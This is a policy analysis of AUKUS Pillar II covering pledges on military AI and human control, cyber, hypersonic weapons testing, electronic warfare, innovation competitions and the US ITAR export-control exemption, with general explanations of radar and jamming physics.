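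References to responsible use began with the first trial. In May 2023 the British defence ministry spoke of "shared values of safe and responsible AI". Its laboratory's account of TORVICE, *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* (2024), added a commitment to international law. The most specific statement came in August 2024, when Britain promised "context-appropriate meaningful human control" in its account of the Project Convergence trial. The Australian account, published the same day, mentioned safe and responsible use but not human control.

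In the British phrase, "context-appropriate" could mean that a person approves every strike, or that a commander sets the area, time and permitted targets and then lets the machine proceed. The release does not specify which contexts call for which kind of control, or who decides. Such vagueness is common in this field. The IET reported that more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed responsible military AI in February 2023, and that human rights advocates objected because the agreement was not binding and did not address AI-guided drones.

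Retraining a model in flight makes the gap more important. Engineers can test a model thoroughly before take-off, but once a team retrains it in the air, the drone is using a version that has not been through those tests. The new version may recognise an additional target but be worse at telling a military lorry from a civilian one. The British defence ministry said that the teams in the 2023 trial applied "test and evaluation processes", but it did not describe them or say whether the teams repeated the tests after each update. Outsiders would learn more from a common rule on retesting than from another general promise of responsible use.

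### Advanced cyber

Cyber work covers defending computer networks and, for armed forces, attacking an opponent's. It matters to every other area of Pillar II. A UUV that accepts instructions from three navies is useful only if nobody else can send it instructions, and an intruder in one partner's network may be able to reach information belonging to all three.

In April 2022 the governments changed "cyber capabilities" to "advanced cyber", again without explanation. They said they would strengthen those capabilities, "including protecting critical communications and operations systems". This suggests a defensive priority, though "including" leaves room for offensive work.

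By August 2023, the United States Studies Centre had found no public announcement of progress. All three countries were pursuing their own cyber initiatives, but none had presented them as part of AUKUS. The centre did find a Pentagon request for $6 million to buy commercial space data in support of a cyber capability, but little indication of what that capability was.

The ministers gave their first real detail in December 2023, when they said they were working with important suppliers to the three navies and providing some of them with "advanced tooling" to improve their security and reveal more about the threats they faced. Suppliers are a weak point because a small company may hold sensitive designs without a government department's defences. The rest of the ministers' statement on cyber largely repeated the wording of April 2022. In September 2024 the leaders mentioned progress on cyber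 in general terms, and the defence ministers' longer statement that month had no cyber item.

The governments have good reasons to keep cyber work secret. A government that describes how it has protected a network also shows attackers where to look next, and an offensive tool can become useless once its target knows about it. Some relevant work may also take place outside AUKUS, through the Five Eyes intelligence group that the three countries share with Canada and New Zealand. But cyber was one of the two areas that officials chose to speed up in July 2022, and secrecy does not explain the lack of even basic figures, such as the number of suppliers that have received the new tools. The governments could publish that number without revealing how the tools work.

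## The April 2022 additions: hypersonics, electronic warfare, innovation and information sharing

Short accounts of the April 2022 expansion tend to mention two new areas, hypersonic weapons and electronic warfare, and leave out the two functional areas, innovation and information sharing. DW's *AUKUS announce collaboration on hypersonic weapons* (2022) opens with hypersonic weapons and electronic warfare, and Security & Defence PLUS lists the same pair in its introduction to the White House's *AUKUS Leaders’ Level Statement* (2022).

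The leaders' wording probably encouraged the mistake. In the White House text of 5 April, Morrison, Johnson and Biden promise "new trilateral cooperation" on electronic warfare and on hypersonics and counter-hypersonics, which they treat as one subject. They promise only to "expand" information sharing and "deepen" cooperation on innovation, as if both were already under way. But the White House fact sheet issued that day, *Implementation of the Australia – United Kingdom – United States Partnership* (2022), presents all four in the same way. The leaders also said they had "committed today" to start the work, while the fact sheet describes it as already under way.

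### Hypersonic weapons and defences against them

Hypersonic weapons fly faster than Mach 5, or five times the speed of sound, and stay in the atmosphere, where they can use the air to steer. Many ballistic missiles also exceed Mach 5, but they climb into space and, once their engines burn out, follow an arc that depends mainly on gravity. Defenders who track the first part of the arc can calculate the rest and aim an interceptor at a point along it. Nicastro says hypersonic weapons are hard to find and stop because they combine speed, manoeuvrability and low flight.

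Low flight matters because the Earth's curve hides the weapon from ground radar for longer. A radar at sea level can detect an object at height *h* out to a distance of roughly √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 km. That distance is about 1,950 km for a ballistic missile 300 km up, but only about 620 km for a weapon gliding at 30 km. Mach 5 at that height is around 1.5 km per second, so the weapon would arrive about seven minutes after it appeared. In that time the defenders would have to identify it, decide what to do and launch an interceptor, while the weapon could still change course.

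The governments did not explain why they put attack and defence in one area. A practical reason is that both need the same test flights. Engineers working on a missile use them to learn how its engine and materials withstand the heat, while those working on defences learn how the hot missile appears on their sensors.

The United States and Australia had already worked together on hypersonic flight for well over a decade. Albon (2024), in *Pentagon announces hypersonic testing pact with UK, Australia*, describes HIFiRE, a secretive ten-year programme that ended in 2017. The two countries used it to flight-test designs for future high-speed weapons. In November 2020 they announced a successor, SCIFiRE, to develop a Mach 5 missile small enough for a fighter aircraft to carry.

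SCIFiRE's missile was to use a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air rushing through it at supersonic speed. Unlike a rocket, the missile doesn't have to carry its own oxygen, but it needs a rocket booster to reach the speed at which the scramjet can start. According to Albon, the work fed into the US Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile, or HACM.

Britain therefore joined two partners with a long head start. Aviation Week's *Britain’s Sovereign Hypersonic Strike Effort Enters New Phase* calls the British capability "long-dormant", and the April 2022 documents gave Britain no particular role. Its contribution has since become clearer in engine testing. In April 2025 British and American government laboratories completed 233 ground runs of a scramjet in six weeks at a NASA centre in Virginia, according to *AUKUS Hypersonic vs Russia and China* (2026) from the defence news site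 Großwald. The article counts this as progress by all three countries, though it names no Australian participant.

Britain aims to have a hypersonic weapon demonstrator by 2030, Pollard told Parliament in *Guided Weapons* (2026). He said Britain had spent more than £400 million on hypersonic and long-range weapons the previous year, but that figure includes joint projects with France, Germany and Italy, so Britain is not relying on AUKUS alone. In March 2026 the missile maker MBDA UK formed a partnership with Hypersonix, an Australian start-up that had just flown a small hypersonic test vehicle. *MBDA UK and Hypersonix forge a “strategic partnership”* (Molinelli, 2026) reports that the two companies will look for Pillar II work together, and that MBDA also hopes to use Hypersonix's technology in European missile projects.

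### Why hypersonics, and why then?

Many people connected the announcement with Ukraine. Russia had invaded six weeks earlier, and in mid-March it claimed to have fired Kinzhal hypersonic missiles at an ammunition warehouse and a fuel depot. *AUKUS to Collaborate on Hypersonics* (Bugos, 2022) reports that General Tod Wolters, the head of US forces in Europe, confirmed on 29 March that Russia had fired several. Wolters thought Russia had meant to frighten people and had failed.

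Russia's invasion of Ukraine may have made the work on hypersonics easier to present to the public, but it was probably not the reason for adding it. The leaders condemned the invasion in their April statement as part of a general commitment to international order, and did not give it as a reason for working on hypersonics. Officials had agreed in December 2021 to look for new areas, and the national security advisers held their review on 10 March, before Russia claimed to have used a hypersonic missile in Ukraine. American officials were also wary of provoking Russia with hypersonic news that month. According to Bugos, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA kept a successful missile test quiet for about two weeks while Biden travelled to Europe, and news of it came out on the same day as the AUKUS announcement.

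China is a more plausible influence. In October 2021, two months before AUKUS officials began looking for new areas, General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, confirmed that China had tested a hypersonic weapon system. DW described the April announcement as an attempt to counter Chinese military influence in the Pacific, though the three leaders again did not mention China.

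The existing US–Australian work is a third explanation, and later events support it best. The two countries already had a missile project, and the United States was short of places to test. Another of its hypersonic weapons, the Air Force's ARRW, had failed three booster tests in 2021. Bugos cites a January 2022 report in which the Pentagon's testing office warned that a shortage of flight corridors and target areas could delay ARRW further. Australia has the Woomera range, where a missile can fly a long way over thinly populated land. No official gave this reason in April 2022, but the hypersonics agreement the three governments eventually signed was about sharing test facilities.

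### China's objection

The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Zhao Lijian said AUKUS "intensifies the arms race and undermines peace and stability in the Asia-Pacific", and told countries in the region to be on higher alert. He also repeated China's complaint about nuclear proliferation, which concerns the submarines.

China was poorly placed to complain, having tested a hypersonic weapon itself the year before, but that does not make the arms-race argument wrong. If each side builds faster missiles because the other has them, both may have less time to judge whether an attack is under way. The problem is worse because hypersonic missiles can carry nuclear weapons, and a radar operator cannot tell whether an approaching one does. Nicastro describes the American programmes as conventionally armed, but in a crisis an opponent would have to trust that this was true.

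The governments have given two answers. The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* describes the hypersonic work as consistent with each partner's international legal obligations. This is a weak reply because no treaty bans conventionally armed hypersonic missiles, and a country can take part in an arms race without breaking the law. The Pentagon's answer is deterrence, the idea that an opponent is less likely to attack if it expects an effective response. This at least addresses the objection, but assumes China will respond with caution instead of more missiles.

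### The 2024 testing agreement

The Hypersonic Flight Test and Experimentation (HyFliTE) arrangement came on 18 November 2024, more than two and a half years after the leaders added hypersonics. The three countries agreed to share test facilities and technical information and to hold up to six flight test campaigns by 2028, with total funding of US$252 million, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Sign Landmark Hypersonics Agreement* (2024). Heidi Shyu, then the Pentagon's head of research, said the tests would serve "offensive and defensive" technologies and would mainly cover heat-resistant materials, propulsion and guidance.

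If all six campaigns go ahead, the funding comes to about $42 million each. That may be enough for useful experiments, but the US Air Force requested $802.8 million for HACM in fiscal year 2026 alone, according to Großwald. It calls HyFliTE "a testing budget, not a weapons programme". The Pentagon's announcement did not mention a joint missile.

The Australian Department of Defence dates the first HyFliTE flight to July 2025. Großwald wrote in March 2026 that nobody had publicly reported one, but the department is a better source on this point. The department says the flight successfully tested important equipment and reduced the risks of later flights, but does not give its speed or distance or describe the vehicle. More flights are due in all three countries between 2026 and 2028.

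In October 2026, The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. Air Force tests new Mach 7 hypersonic cruise missile in Australia* reported that the US Air Force had released at least one HACM over an Australian test range. Großwald had earlier put the missile a year behind schedule. HACM grew out of US–Australian work that came before AUKUS and would probably exist without Pillar II, though it is easy to mistake for a Pillar II product.

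### Electronic warfare

Armed forces depend on radio signals for radar, navigation and communication. Nicastro divides electronic warfare into attacking an opponent's signals, protecting one's own, and listening to signals to learn who is transmitting and from where. The most familiar form of attack is jamming, which means transmitting noise on a receiver's frequency so that the receiver can't pick out the real signal.

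A radar is especially vulnerable to jamming because it relies on detecting the echo of its own pulse. The pulse weakens with the square of the distance on the way to an aircraft and again on the way back, so the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance. Noise from a jammer on the aircraft travels only one way and falls with the square. At long range, even a modest jammer can drown out the echo. Halving the distance makes the echo 16 times stronger but the noise only four times stronger, so at some point the operator can see the approaching aircraft again.

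Radar designers try to lengthen that distance by concentrating the beam, raising its power or changing frequency faster than the jammer can follow. Radios can also hop between frequencies, and crews can practise operating with poor communications. Allies have an extra reason to prepare together, because one country's jammer can disrupt another's radio. They also gain from pooling recordings of foreign radars, since a warning receiver works best on signals it can match to a known source.

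In April 2022 the three governments promised only to "share understanding of tools, techniques, and technology" so that their forces could operate amid electronic warfare. Breaking Defense's *AUKUS nations commit to developing hypersonics, drone subs, cyber* (2022) called these promises vague. They were modest, with no joint equipment or trial date, but sharing knowledge was a sensible first step. Countries guard their jamming techniques closely, because an opponent who learns how one works can design around it.

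Little about the electronic warfare work has become public since. In late 2023 the Pentagon announced prize competitions on subjects including electronic warfare, and that year's TORVICE trial of AI in robotic vehicles included jamming. Australia's 2026 account of Pillar II achievements describes work on undersea systems, AI, quantum clocks and hypersonics, but its only item on electronic warfare is a downloadable document in the list of resources.

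The most recent sign of activity comes from the undersea work. The U.S. Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting*, from May 2026, lists electronic warfare among the purposes of the new payloads for underwater vehicles, but does not specify what such a payload would do. A vehicle near the surface could, for instance, raise an antenna to listen for ships' radars or carry a jammer close to an opponent's coast.

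### Innovation

The innovation group had the vaguest subject of the eight groups. Its task was to help each country develop military technology faster, and in particular to bring commercial products into use sooner. Companies outside the defence industry now lead in many fields that matter to armed forces, such as small drones and software. A military purchase can take so long that the product is out of date when it arrives, and a small company may run out of money while it waits.

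The main public result is a series of competitions that began in 2024. Each government invites companies to solve the same kind of problem and gives the winners development contracts. The Australian Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, UK Defence Innovation and the American Defense Innovation Unit run the competitions jointly. For 2025 they chose the problem of communicating with and controlling underwater vehicles.

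Britain announced its winners in May 2026. Four suppliers shared £3 million, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project*. They included A-2i, a tiny consultancy in Dorset, and MSI Transducers, an American company near Boston. In July Australia gave A$6.2 million to BAE Systems Australia, L3Harris Integrated Mission Systems Australia and Mission Systems. The three companies are to demonstrate their technology by the end of the year (Australian Defence Magazine, *AUKUS Pillar 2 Challenge winners announced*, 2026).

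The British award to an American supplier is encouraging because it shows a government will pay for another partner's idea. The Australian list is a less obvious success for commercial technology, because BAE and L3Harris are large defence contractors with little need of a competition to reach the navy. The awards are also small and don't guarantee later orders. DAS and SEA, two of the British winners, showed underwater technology at Maritime Big Play in October 2026, five months after the announcement. That is quick by defence standards, but the group's purpose was to get products into service, and nobody has yet announced a purchase.

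### Information sharing and export controls

In April 2022 the governments made supporting the other areas the information-sharing group's "first priority". Australia, Britain and the United States already exchanged intelligence through the Five Eyes, but joint engineering depends on drawings, software and test results, many of which belong to companies. American export law covers such material as well as finished weapons.

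Suppose an American company has designed a heat-resistant nose for a hypersonic missile, and an engineer in Brisbane needs the drawing and some test results to fit an instrument to it. The State Department runs rules known as ITAR under the Arms Export Control Act. These rules include the US Munitions List, which lists controlled military items. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* explains how the Act, ITAR and the list fit together. The missile is on the list, so the rules also cover technical information about it.

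Before AUKUS changed the rules, the company would normally have needed State Department approval to email her the drawing, or even to show it to her on a screen in California, because the rules treat that as an export too. She would also have needed permission to send it on to a British colleague. The delay might be tolerable for one drawing, but engineers on a joint project exchange documents constantly, and each new participant or change of purpose could require another application. The researcher Tom Corben said the controls determine whether an Australian technician is "even allowed to look at that technology" (Export Compliance Daily, *AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From Trade Controls, Researcher Says*, 2025).

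The controls exist because every additional company with a copy of the drawing gives foreign intelligence services another place to steal it from, so the American exemption had conditions. In December 2023 Congress allowed the State Department to exempt Australia and Britain from most licences once it had found their export controls "comparable" to the American ones. The department could not make that finding by the first deadline, in April 2024. Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the delay "very unfortunate".

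The U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) introduced the exemption four months later, and it took effect on 1 September 2024. Britain brought in a matching general licence the same day. Australia changed its law and created new offences, which applied from March 2025. It accepted tighter controls at home in return for easier access to American technology.

Companies can use the American exemption only if everyone in the transaction is an approved user or has registered with the State Department. More than 700 British and Australian organisations have joined, according to Squire Patton Boggs. The item also must not be on the Excluded Technologies List, which the department published along with the exemption. Companies still have to apply for a licence for anything on that list, though the department set up a faster process for Australia, Britain and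 Canada.

The engineer in Brisbane may therefore be little better off. Großwald reports that the list covers hypersonics and that HyFliTE can continue through government channels while companies remain restricted. Squire Patton Boggs notes that the list also includes classified payloads for underwater vehicles, even though such payloads are the subject of Pillar II's first signature project.

The State Department reports a more favourable figure: in a sample period, only about 18% of relevant requests fell outside the exemption because of the list. That suggests the exemption does ease routine trade, but the figure counts a request for a spare part the same as one for a missile design. Pillar II is supposed to concentrate on the most advanced technology, where the exclusions are most likely to apply. Companies may also avoid proposing joint work that they expect the list to block, and the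 figure would not include those projects.

When the department made the exemption final in December 2025, it left the list unchanged but promised to review it annually for five years, according to Hogan Lovells' *US Department of State issues Final Rule implementing AUKUS exemptions*. In May 2026 the three defence ministers promised "expeditious and practical steps" to shorten the list. Squire Patton Boggs found no published change when it analysed the announcement, and in July the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, was still urging Congress to cut the list.

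Other allies may soon get some of the same treatment. On 3 December 2026 Fleet White, the American official responsible for arms transfers, said he expected the State Department to begin issuing general licences the following month, which would let trusted allies receive less sensitive military items without separate permits. The Korea Daily's *ITAR general license* (2026) reports that he cited the AUKUS exemption as a precedent while discussing South Korea. If the plan goes ahead, Australia and Britain will have less of an advantage in routine trade, and the value of their special status will depend more on access to technologies the list still excludes.
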